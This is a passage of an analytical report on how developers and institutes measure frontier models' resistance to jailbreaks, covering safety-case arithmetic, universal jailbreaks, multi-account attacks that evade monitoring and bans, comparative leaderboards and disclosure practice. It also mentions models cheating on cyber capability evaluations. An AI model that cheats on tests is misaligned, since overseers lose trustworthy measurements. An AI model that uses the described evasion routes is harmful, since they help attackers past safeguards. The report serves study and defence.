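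The premise is easy to accept for a lone novice. UK AISI's staff break safeguards professionally and often have inside information, so if they need weeks, a beginner working alone would probably need much longer. But the example deliberately excludes criminal groups and state hackers, who may be as skilled as the testers and have more time. A developer therefore can't use it to argue that its cyber safeguards would stop them.

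Even good testers' attacks are less useful for estimating remaining risk once the developer has trained on them. In the example, the developer learns from the red team's prompts only through the patching process it also uses on the live service. Real developers separate improvement from measurement less strictly. OpenAI used one set of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks both to improve its biology monitor and to measure the improvement.

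The safety case also requires the model to behave in tests as it does in normal use. In 2025 Clymer and colleagues thought this was a safe assumption, partly because language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably. It looks less safe since AISI reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on a task is different from pretending to be well protected, and it doesn't mean that models help attackers more outside tests. But it can distort the capability scores used in the uplift model.

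### When attackers share a jailbreak

Comparing the average tester with the average novice makes sense only if every attacker has to find their own jailbreak. If attackers share jailbreaks, the risk depends on how quickly any of them finds one. If 1,000 people each had an independent one in 1,000 chance of finding a jailbreak, the chance that at least one would succeed is 63%. A red team of 20 could therefore miss a jailbreak that a group this large would find, even if the team were far better than the typical attacker.

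Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a way to rewrite any question, automatically or with trivial effort, so that the model answers as an unrestricted model would. This definition is stricter than counting passing answers to a set of test questions. The delay E drops almost to zero at the same time for everyone who has a copy of such a jailbreak.

The main formula can't represent the sharing of jailbreaks, because it treats attempts as independent. Clymer and colleagues deal with sharing through continued testing and the simulation, but the simulation also optimistically assumes that news of a jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt or when they start. A widely advertised jailbreak could easily attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

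The developer also has to notice the jailbreak before it can respond. Public sharing is fairly easy to watch for and, judging by Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, may be rare for the best-protected subjects. Private sharing is more worrying. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, the armed group Boko Haram is reportedly training its members in jailbreaking. This doesn't show that they have a universal jailbreak, but a member with a trainer is no longer the lone novice the safety case assumes. A method taught in person also won't turn up on social media, so the developer would have to detect it in its own traffic.

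### Six measures and what they miss

A developer that wanted to write such a safety case would have to build it from the kinds of figures that companies and institutes already publish:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | successful attempts ÷ all attempts |
| Expert hours to the first universal jailbreak | hours worked before the first success, added up over all testers |
| Recall | harmful exchanges caught ÷ all harmful exchanges |
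| False positive rate | harmless requests blocked ÷ all harmless requests |
| Flags raised during an attack | number of attempts × share of attempts flagged |
| Capability left after a jailbreak | (score with jailbreak − score from guessing) ÷ (normal score − score from guessing) |

The attack success rate depends on which attacks the testers tried, what they asked for and who judged the answers. A common mistake in jailbreak studies is to compare one system's results on first attempts with another's best of several. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. The institutes' 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed how much a few extra attempts can raise the rate.

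A rate can also be measured exactly and still be useless. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, a study could define a harmful answer as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure that perfectly. A more realistic example is a judge that counts any answer without a refusal as a success, even when the answer is nonsense.

Even if no attack succeeds in testing, the true success rate may be above zero. Suppose a tester picks 1,000 attacks at random from a large collection and none of them works. If the true success rate were 0.3%, the chance of this result would be only about 5% (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰), so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. This limit holds only for attacks like those in the collection, so it doesn't cover an attacker who invents a new kind or adjusts each attempt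 after the last one fails.

**Expert hours** come closer to what the safety case needs, but a report that a jailbreak took "six hours" could mean six hours of work by one person or 30 by a team of five. The number also depends on what the testers could see and on how many questions a universal jailbreak had to answer. Luck strongly affects the time to the first success, so the next jailbreak could take ten times as long or a tenth of the time. If the testers find nothing, their hours give only a lower limit for people who work as they did, and automated attackers work differently.

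To calculate a classifier's recall, a developer has to know how many harmful exchanges there were. It can know this for a test set but not for live traffic, where the attacks that every classifier misses look like ordinary use. A classifier with 95% recall on last year's jailbreaks may therefore have nearly zero recall on a new one.

**False positive rate.** Small differences matter at scale. As an illustration, a false positive rate of 0.38% blocks 3,800 of a million harmless requests, and a rate of 0.05% blocks 500. (Anthropic has reported these two percentages for different generations of its classifiers, though the first counted conversations and the second counted queries.)

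The share of flags that are correct depends on both the false positive rate and recall. Suppose the same traffic also contained 100 harmful requests and the classifier caught 95 of them. At the lower false positive rate, 95 of 595 flags (16%) would be correct, compared with 2.4% at the higher rate. A developer that banned people after one flag would mostly ban innocent users, even with an excellent classifier, so it has good reason to wait for several flags.

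A jailbreak that ruins the model's answers is much less dangerous than one that leaves them intact. Testers can measure the damage by comparing test scores with and without the jailbreak, after subtracting the score expected from guessing. Under one attack, Claude Opus 4's score on a science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model kept only about 15% of its ability above chance, compared with 44% of its raw score. This measure can understate the risk. Testers often use harmless exam questions, and a jailbreak could damage performance on those but spare the one skill an attacker wants. The attacker could also make up for bad answers by asking several times. OpenAI avoided much of this problem by testing GPT-5.6 on long cybersecurity tasks.

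### What flags are worth

The developer can use the number of classifier flags on an account to decide when to ban it, which limits how many times an attacker can try. Suppose each jailbreak attempt has an independent 1% chance of working. Over 69 attempts, the attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99⁶⁹). If every failure raises a flag and the developer bans the account after the tenth flag, the attacker gets only ten attempts, and the chance falls to about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

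So a ban can make a mediocre classifier much more effective, but this depends on how many accounts the attacker has and how many failed attempts the classifiers flag. An attacker with seven accounts gets 70 tries and is back to even odds. If the classifiers flag only one failure in ten, the ban comes much later, and the chance of success on a single account rises to roughly 60%.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to a universal jailbreak, because the attempts are no longer independent. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 50 questions would need about 5,000 attempts and would almost certainly be banned. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker might need 100 attempts to find it and then one for each remaining question. Someone who copied the jailbreak could skip those first 100 attempts and avoid the flags they triggered.

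*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues at UK AISI, reported in February 2026 an automated method that beat leading classifiers but raised many flags in the process. This result favours monitoring across an account's traffic over judging each request alone.

### Monitoring across accounts

An attacker can respond to account monitoring by spreading the work over many accounts so that no single account looks suspicious. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a test attack of this kind for cybersecurity exercises. An ordinary monitor, which judges one conversation at a time, caught it only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

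The defence starts with the ordinary monitor's score for each request. It then groups the conversation with similar ones from other accounts. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious conversations, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and checks whether they form one attack. Most requests never reach that last check, so the defence added almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

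Brown and colleagues hid attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, so an attack could count as caught after doing most of its damage. They therefore also measured how many harmful steps came before the first refusal, which came about 30% earlier with their system than with the ordinary monitor. During a two-month red-teaming exercise, the system also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variations of the same attack on different accounts.

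This last result is encouraging for the problem of shared jailbreaks. Copying a jailbreak takes little effort, but the copies resemble each other, and a system that compares accounts can use that resemblance. The main doubt is whether the method would work at scale, because its advantage shrank as the amount of harmless traffic grew, and a popular service has far more than 100 harmless conversations for every attack. The method also requires the developer to keep and compare its users' conversations, which some business customers will dislike.

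*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) concerns people who copy a model by collecting its answers. This isn't jailbreaking, but it raises the same problem of detecting activity spread across many accounts. In one campaign that Anthropic reported, more than 3,500 accounts exchanged over 151 million messages with its models in three months. Anthropic linked the accounts because they all used one fixed prompt. Another operation relayed almost 300,000 requests from its own customers through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about six requests per account per day. If such traffic has the same statistical pattern as ordinary users' traffic, no monitor that only reads requests can tell the two apart.

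Besides reading, a developer can slow some accounts at random, which in the same paper's simulations exposed every campaign that moved the delayed work to its other accounts. Developers can also make accounts harder to replace. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) recommends stronger identity or payment checks, since a defence that follows users over time fails if they can discard one identity and take another. In the earlier illustration, the attacker needed seven accounts to undo the effect of a ban. A novice working alone could get seven email addresses for almost nothing, but would have serious difficulty getting seven verified identities.

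## Comparing safeguards across developers

Anthropic and OpenAI each tested their safeguards with their own questions, testers and definition of success, so the results don't show which company's safeguards are stronger. A fair comparison needs one group of testers to attack several companies' models in the same way. UK AISI, CAISI, FAR.AI and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis have published comparisons across developers. These show that safeguards vary widely, but their results for the best-defended models seem contradictory at first.

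### From ten minutes to seven hours

By December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that month, the jailbroken models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similarly capable models with no safeguards.

Some models had become much harder to break, however. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one leading model. Breaking another, released six months later, took an expert more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. Both models came out in 2024 or 2025, and in both cases the expert sought help with biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects.

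UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison involves only two models, and UK AISI names neither. If different companies made them, part of the gap may reflect differences between the companies rather than progress over time. That is quite possible, because UK AISI also found large differences among very recent models. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak.

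UK AISI attributes most of this variation to how much work a company puts into its defences and which models it applies them to. The institute also found jailbreaks much more easily outside biology, partly because a developer can block more in a subject with few harmless uses.

More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. UK AISI compared models' scores on a graduate-level science test with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition, and the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can be easier to attack if it can interpret a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't.

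### The same 1,500 attacks on four models

In FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok), and identified the models by name. They built 1,000 attacks by randomly combining jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. An experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for another 500.

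The attacks were meant to get answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subjects: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half the requests asked for technical details with little or no legitimate use, and the other half were more general but plainly harmful.

Trying every attack on every request and model would have taken more than two million attempts, so the researchers screened attacks in three rounds. An attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a subject, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. Only attacks that passed the last round counted as universal for a given model and subject. An attack that worked on exactly 75% of requests would fail the first round by chance only about 3% of the time, so the screening by itself should have missed few universal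 attacks.

| Measure | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Modelled cost of a chemical jailbreak | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Modelled cost of a cyber jailbreak | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
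| Modelled cost of a biological jailbreak | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Plain biological requests blocked before the model answered | 82% | 99% | 100% | 90% |
| Plain cyber requests blocked before the model answered | 0% | 0% | 100% | 88% |

In all, 448 attacks were universal on Grok 4.5 in at least one subject, compared with 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks succeeded, although the expert hadn't tailored them to any particular model. Grok also answered 15 of the 180 technical requests at least once in ten tries without any jailbreak.

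The last two rows show how often each company's service rejected a harmful request before its model produced anything, with no jailbreak in use. Gemini's service rejected nearly all the biological requests and none of the cyber ones, and no attack was universal on Gemini in biology. Grok shows the same pattern. This suggests that both companies had an effective filter for biology and relied mainly on the model's own refusals for other subjects. Other defences can also stop these attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol's service rejected only about 1% of the chemical requests in advance, yet no attack was universal on it in chemistry.

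Fable 5's perfect record needs qualification because Timm and colleagues didn't measure how many harmless requests each service blocked. When they tested Fable 5 in July, Anthropic was deliberately blocking almost all biology questions. FAR.AI had also red-teamed earlier safeguards for Anthropic and OpenAI, so those companies may have had more practice against such attacks.

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), argues in its title that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. An attacker refused by one model can try another, which matters for any help that both models can give. It matters less when the best-protected model is also the most capable, because jailbreaking Grok won't give an attacker an exploit that only a stronger model can write.

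### What a jailbreak costs

Timm and colleagues' simplest measure of cost is the amount they spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. In the random search, this came to about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten variations of the same trick reveal fewer weaknesses than ten unrelated attacks. The researchers therefore also modelled an attacker who tests candidates one at a time and stops at the first that works:

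cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

The modelled attacker tries each candidate jailbreak on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. Each remaining candidate gets a full test of 103 attempts, enough to be fairly confident that it is universal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt costs 5 cents, a tenth of candidates pass the quick check and one in 50 of all candidates is universal. The average candidate then takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts and costs about 88 cents, so the attacker can expect to spend about $44 to find a universal one. The correction raises that figure if the successful candidates are mostly copies of one another. Without the quick check, the estimated cost of a chemical jailbreak of Gemini rises from $307 to $3,300.

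If no attack succeeded, the formula would give an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues assume the highest success rate that is still plausible after zero successes, which is about three successes in the whole pool of candidates. They are 95% confident that an attacker using their method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. The true cost could be $15,000 or $1 million, or this kind of search might never succeed.

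Every model-subject pair without a universal jailbreak gets the same lower bound, including Grok 4.5 in biology. The bound therefore can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either is harder to break than Grok 4.5 in biology. FAR.AI's claim that costs vary "by over a hundredfold" compares an estimate for the weaker models with this lower bound for the stronger ones.

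The dollar figures also assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for ranking models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay. A different method could cost much less than the lower bound. At an illustrative rate of $200 an hour, an expert who broke a model in eight hours would cost $1,600.

### Why UK AISI broke GPT-5.6 and FAR.AI did not

UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to its launch, often within hours. FAR.AI found none on GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July. Both results can be correct because the two groups ran very different tests.

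The biggest difference is probably that UK AISI could keep adapting its attacks to OpenAI's defences. FAR.AI prepared its attacks in advance and left out methods that adapt to a live model, because running them on hundreds of requests would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, on which fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

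UK AISI had inside information about the safeguards and could concentrate on one company's system. FAR.AI sent ordinary requests through the API and tried the same attacks on every model. UK AISI also let the models use tools over many steps, whereas FAR.AI tested only chat.

FAR.AI also tested the released product, after OpenAI had worked on fixing the jailbreaks UK AISI reported. UK AISI expected to find more like them, though. The results for GPT-5.5 differ in the same way. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, but UK AISI had broken an earlier version of the model's cyber safeguards in six hours.

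The results from FAR.AI and UK AISI are good evidence, respectively, that GPT-5.6 Sol can withstand people who copy and combine known jailbreaks and that a skilled team with inside information could jailbreak it. Neither test covers a skilled attacker who has time to adapt but no inside information.

### A minimum standard

Timm and colleagues consider withstanding their attacks a minimum requirement for every frontier model, but not enough to make one secure. In their view, a developer whose model fails has neglected defences that its competitors already use.

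They recommend several layers, most of which Anthropic or OpenAI has in some form: probes on the model's activations, separate filters for inputs and outputs, and monitoring of the model's reasoning. The filters should cover the whole conversation and any text inside images. A user can ask for an encoded answer, but the developer doesn't have to train the model to follow such instructions in its private reasoning, so the reasoning may stay readable and be worth monitoring. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less revealing, which is a reason not to rely on this layer alone.

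Developers should also train models to prioritise safety instructions over anything a user writes, so that a user can't authorise forbidden content. They should test models against combinations of known jailbreaks, which often work better than any one technique.

Meeting the standard is harder than FAR.AI suggests when it says companies can do so "simply by implementing best-practice defenses" that others have already described. In the same paper, FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. A company also has to tune its filters so that legitimate users will tolerate them, and the standard sets no limit on false positives.

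### How grading changes the result

FAR.AI used an automated grader to decide which attacks had worked. An answer counted as a success if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half the harmful points the researchers had listed for it.

To check the grader, five of FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 responses. The grader's verdict differed from the first human label on 84 of them. Reviewers judged those 84 again without seeing either verdict and changed 18 of the human labels. By the corrected labels, the grader wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

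When successes are rare, a few disputed answers can change the measured success rate substantially. The sample included 100 responses from GPT-5.5. The grader counted two of them as jailbreaks, and the first human reviewers counted five others. The second review rejected all seven, which left a success rate of 0%.

For Grok and Gemini, missed successes are the bigger problem. If the grader missed successes evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% (0.90 × 0.764), below the 75% threshold. The true number of universal jailbreaks on these two models is therefore probably higher than FAR.AI's count. Grading errors are much less likely to explain the zeros on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, since a strong attack should have got through the easier first round at least occasionally.

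Nobody checked whether the answers were accurate. The red-teamers weren't specialists in the five subjects, and they judged whether an answer was detailed and relevant enough for a specialist to assess. Some of the universal jailbreaks may therefore have produced confidently worded but wrong answers.

How researchers combine results can matter as much as how they grade each answer. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) reports worst-case safety rates below 6% under attack. These may not be directly comparable with FAR.AI's results for OpenAI, which sound much better, because a worst-case rate normally counts a request as safe only if the model withstands every attack tried on it. If ten attacks each worked on a different tenth of the requests, the worst-case rate would be zero, even though none of the attacks would be close to universal.

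### A score that includes harmless requests

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index in December that fills one of the gaps in FAR.AI's leaderboard. The index combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether models keep refusing under common jailbreak techniques. A model gains points for refusing harmful requests and for answering similar harmless ones, with refusals counting for more.

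Suppose the score were an average in which refusing harmful requests counted twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refused everything would get 67 out of 100, while one that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would get 90. FAR.AI's method would rank the model that refused everything higher. But a single score hides whether a low result comes from dangerous answers or needless refusals.

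The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes the grading less controversial but leaves out the dual-use work that causes developers the most trouble. A model could score very well on the index and still refuse to help a security engineer test a company's own software. Artificial Analysis plans to add subtler harms and more sophisticated attacks in later versions.

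### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

The announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary as saying that "American AI dominates", so the method deserves a close look. US companies may already have trained their models against a common jailbreak, and if so, a less familiar one would have produced a smaller gap. CAISI may also have tested the models under different conditions. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* says that CAISI ran the models on its own computers from their weights, the numbers a model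 learns in training. That can't be true of GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, because their developers don't release the weights. The results for those two may therefore reflect company filters as well as trained refusals.

The evaluation also included gpt-oss, which is a fairer comparison with DeepSeek because OpenAI releases its weights. TechRepublic gives a range of 5% to 12% for the US models. If that range includes gpt-oss, refusal training alone can withstand a common jailbreak far better than DeepSeek's did.

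A later evaluation, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), was less favourable to American developers. It tested a model released in June by Z.ai, a Beijing company. CAISI wrote 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose and used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model. It scored compliance and useful detail separately. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even under the best jailbreak, and that jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

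The result was very different when the requests didn't sound malicious. On ten exploit-development tasks, GLM-5.2 never refused in up to 300 messages. A test made up only of openly malicious requests would have missed this. GLM-5.2 can detect a stated bad purpose, but much of the work in a cyberattack can be done without stating one. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than the US models.

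CAISI tested the US models in this comparison with their classifiers switched on and the Chinese models with none. This setup fairly reflects what an attacker would face, since someone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own computer can leave filters out, but it doesn't allow a fair comparison of how reliably each company trained its model to refuse.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers another Chinese model, from Moonshot AI. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the evaluation. The institutes report no jailbreak test, and they had switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure what those models could do. The assessment therefore compares the models' capabilities but doesn't rank their safeguards.

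### Models that anyone can download

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and run it. Most of the protections that Anthropic and OpenAI have built can't be enforced on downloaded copies. The developer can't see users' conversations, ban users or make them run a classifier. It also can't withdraw a copy or fix a jailbreak after people have downloaded the model. Trained refusals are the only safeguard that comes with the weights, and UK AISI found that basic techniques can remove them cheaply. CAISI measured only what people can obtain by prompting, so it describes its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on misuse.

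Strong safeguards on the best closed models can still give defenders time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. UK AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". Its 2025 report used outside data to estimate that open-weight models were four to eight months behind closed ones. CAISI's later results fit that estimate. GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to a US model released six months earlier, and its cyber ability matched that of one released four months earlier.

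The buffer may be shorter for some attacks. Kimi K3 completed the institutes' simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot planned to release the model's weights. GPT-5.5 had done equally well on a 32-step exercise in April. One success in ten attempts is too little data for a precise comparison, and Kimi K3 was well behind the best US models overall. Even so, OpenAI's filters on GPT-5.5 could have kept this ability from attackers for only a few months.

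A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing harmful documents from its training data. If someone then removes the model's refusals, it should reveal much less harmful information. UK AISI reported early evidence that such filtering can prevent a model from learning harmful abilities while leaving harmless ones intact. It was unclear how precisely the method could target harmful abilities, or how well it would work in practice.

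Filtering training data probably suits biology better than cybersecurity. Some biological threats depend on specialised knowledge that a developer might be able to leave out, whereas writing an exploit draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. An attacker could try to restore the missing knowledge by giving the model the relevant documents or training it on them, but that should take more work than removing refusals, since the attacker has to find the documents first. Developers have to filter the data before training, so filtering can't improve the safety of models that people have already downloaded.

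## Agreements, access and disclosure

CAISI could test GLM-5.2's refusals without asking Z.ai, because anyone can download the model. To attack a closed model before its release, or to see how its classifiers score each attempt, an institute needs the developer's cooperation. Both institutes get it through voluntary agreements:

| Date | Government side | Developer | What the agreement covers |
|---|---|---|---|
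| 29 August 2024 | US AISI | Anthropic and OpenAI | Early access to major new models, and joint work on reducing their risks |
| 13 February 2025 | UK government | Anthropic | Continued research with UK AISI on capabilities and security risks |
| 21 July 2025 | UK government | OpenAI | Possible exchange of technical information and joint work on safeguards |
| 11 December 2025 | UK government | Google DeepMind | Priority technical access for UK AISI, and joint research |
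| 18 February 2026 | UK AISI | ElevenLabs, a voice AI company | Research on the security of AI voices |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Tests before and after release, and research |
| 5 May 2026 | UK AISI | Microsoft | Research on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards |

The 2024 agreements let the American institute evaluate models and work with the companies on reducing risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024). Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) points out that they were not legally binding. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

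By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers often supply models with reduced or no safeguards, and that testing can take place in classified settings. The Associated Press reported in 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its research, so many of these evaluations probably have no public record.

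Britain was testing models before it signed its memoranda. UK AISI has tested Google DeepMind's most capable models since November 2023, according to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). In April 2024, the UK and US institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them.

The three British memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, but they differ in how much they promise. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) lists things the partners "may" do. Only the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) promises UK AISI priority access to models. It also has a fixed term of 36 months.

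Microsoft's agreements partly cover testing methods. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes building shared datasets and repeatable methods with NIST, and studying with UK AISI how well safeguards work.

### Who decides on release and publication

None of the British memoranda gives UK AISI a say over when a model is released or specifies who decides which findings become public. NIST's announcement of CAISI's 2026 agreements does not address either point.

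In practice, a bad test result delays a release only if the developer chooses to wait. The UK government says UK AISI's findings help companies make their own deployment decisions. OpenAI launched GPT-5 while still fixing a jailbreak that beat every layer of the biological safeguards, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 while UK AISI was still extending its attack. The US government did force Fable 5 off the market, but it used export controls, a power unrelated to the testing agreements.

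Developers also write most of the public record. The institutes wrote the 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but in September 2025 AISI published only a short post that referred readers to Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts. Since then, most of the detailed jailbreak results on named models have appeared in system cards, where the developer chooses which numbers to publish. CAISI's reported view that Fable 5's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong" is public only because Anthropic repeated it.

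Third-party testers outside government have similar complaints. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release. In an AI Frontiers article written with Rich Barton-Cooper of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he reports that companies listen to findings but dispute their severity and set their own timetables for fixes. He and Barton-Cooper argue that developers have a reason to play down jailbreaks, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing.

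OpenAI reported that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6 and expected to find more. A company that cared only about its image would have left that out. UK AISI also published its own finding on GPT-5.5, so a developer that misreports a test risks being publicly contradicted. Some secrecy about working jailbreaks is also necessary.

But this only defends the findings that do appear, and readers can't tell why Astra's system card reports no government jailbreak test. A short standard statement for every government test would fix much of this. It could give the version tested, the access granted, the number of forbidden questions and the hours spent, and attackers would learn almost nothing from it.

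### Access that a company can withdraw

An institute that embarrasses a developer could lose its access to the next model. Developers can easily withhold access, as Anthropic did when it kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of UK AISI's pre-release tests. So far, though, unwelcome results haven't always led to a loss of access. UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, and OpenAI still gave the institute live classifier feedback and the monitor's chain of thought for GPT-5.6. Government funding also makes it easier for an institute to report unwelcome results, because it doesn't risk losing a paying customer, as a private contractor does.

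The British government has other reasons to stay on good terms with these companies. Its memorandum with OpenAI also covers data centres and the use of AI in public services, and the one with Google DeepMind covers a possible version of Gemini for government departments. The department that signed them also runs UK AISI. Both documents state that they don't affect procurement decisions, which helps prevent a direct bargain over government contracts but does less about a minister who wants a company's investment and would prefer not to annoy it. CAISI is in a similar position, since NIST describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government. The published results don't suggest that either institute has softened a finding, but it would be hard for outsiders to tell.

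Time is a more practical problem, because testers often have only weeks before a launch and the developer may keep changing the safeguards until the last day. UK AISI never managed to verify GPT-5.5's final configuration. Longer windows before launch would help, but developers keep retraining their classifiers afterwards, so a clean result for the launch version would soon be out of date. Continuing access seems more valuable. CAISI's agreements allow tests after release, and UK AISI worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards for about three months, through two product launches. However, when testers find a vulnerability after release, the public can already use the model, which matters most for harms that happen quickly, such as cyberattacks.

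Privileged access also makes some defences look weaker than an outsider would find them. "Six hours" therefore shouldn't be read as the time a criminal would need, but this is a poor reason to give testers less access, since they have so little time. It would be better for one team to develop an attack with full access, and then for another team to try to develop one from scratch using ordinary accounts, with bans switched on. Developers already run bug bounties, which are close to the second test.

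### Reporting a bypass

Government testers can call the developer's engineers when they find a flaw, but independent researchers need a channel for reporting one. Software security settled on a procedure for this decades ago. The finder reports the flaw privately, the vendor gets a limited time to fix it, and then the finder may publish. CERT/CC, a US coordination centre, has passed such reports to every affected vendor since 1988.

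In September 2025 UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber security agency, proposed adapting the procedure to jailbreaks, which they call safeguard bypasses. AISI announced the work in *From bugs to bypasses*. The proposal covers bounty and disclosure programmes and draws on UK AISI's experience of judging a public red-teaming competition, according to Professional Security.

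Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* sets out the main recommendations. A programme should define its scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success. The developer should look for and address weaknesses itself before inviting anyone else. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique IDs. The two agencies also warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work, and that a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer.

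Most disclosure practice carries over from software without much trouble. Scope matters even more for jailbreaks, since there is no agreed definition of a universal jailbreak. Triage, the sorting of reports by urgency, is harder because a chatbot may answer the same prompt differently each time, and judging whether an answer is dangerous can require a biologist or an exploit developer. The agencies left open how to rate a bypass when nobody knows where the model will be used.

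Jailbreaks differ from ordinary software bugs in how they can be repaired. A programmer can often find the faulty line behind a bug and replace it. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, observes that flaws in machine learning models are often harder to identify precisely, though they can be easy to exploit, because data shapes the models rather than a programmer's logic. A developer can train a classifier to block a reported jailbreak and its close variants, but can't be sure of having removed the whole class.

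The case for the usual disclosure deadline is weaker for jailbreaks than for software flaws, because a published jailbreak can still show readers where to look for the next one. Publishing a software flaw after the repair does little harm to anyone who has installed the repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would therefore let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period, while keeping the full prompts and harmful answers confidential. They are more optimistic than most about repairs, and point to methods that block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Anthropic's retraining experiment partly supports them, although its test prompts were not written to beat the retrained classifier.

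Developers of hosted models can update the service for every user at once, an advantage over software vendors, whose patches protect only those who install them.

### What bug bounties add

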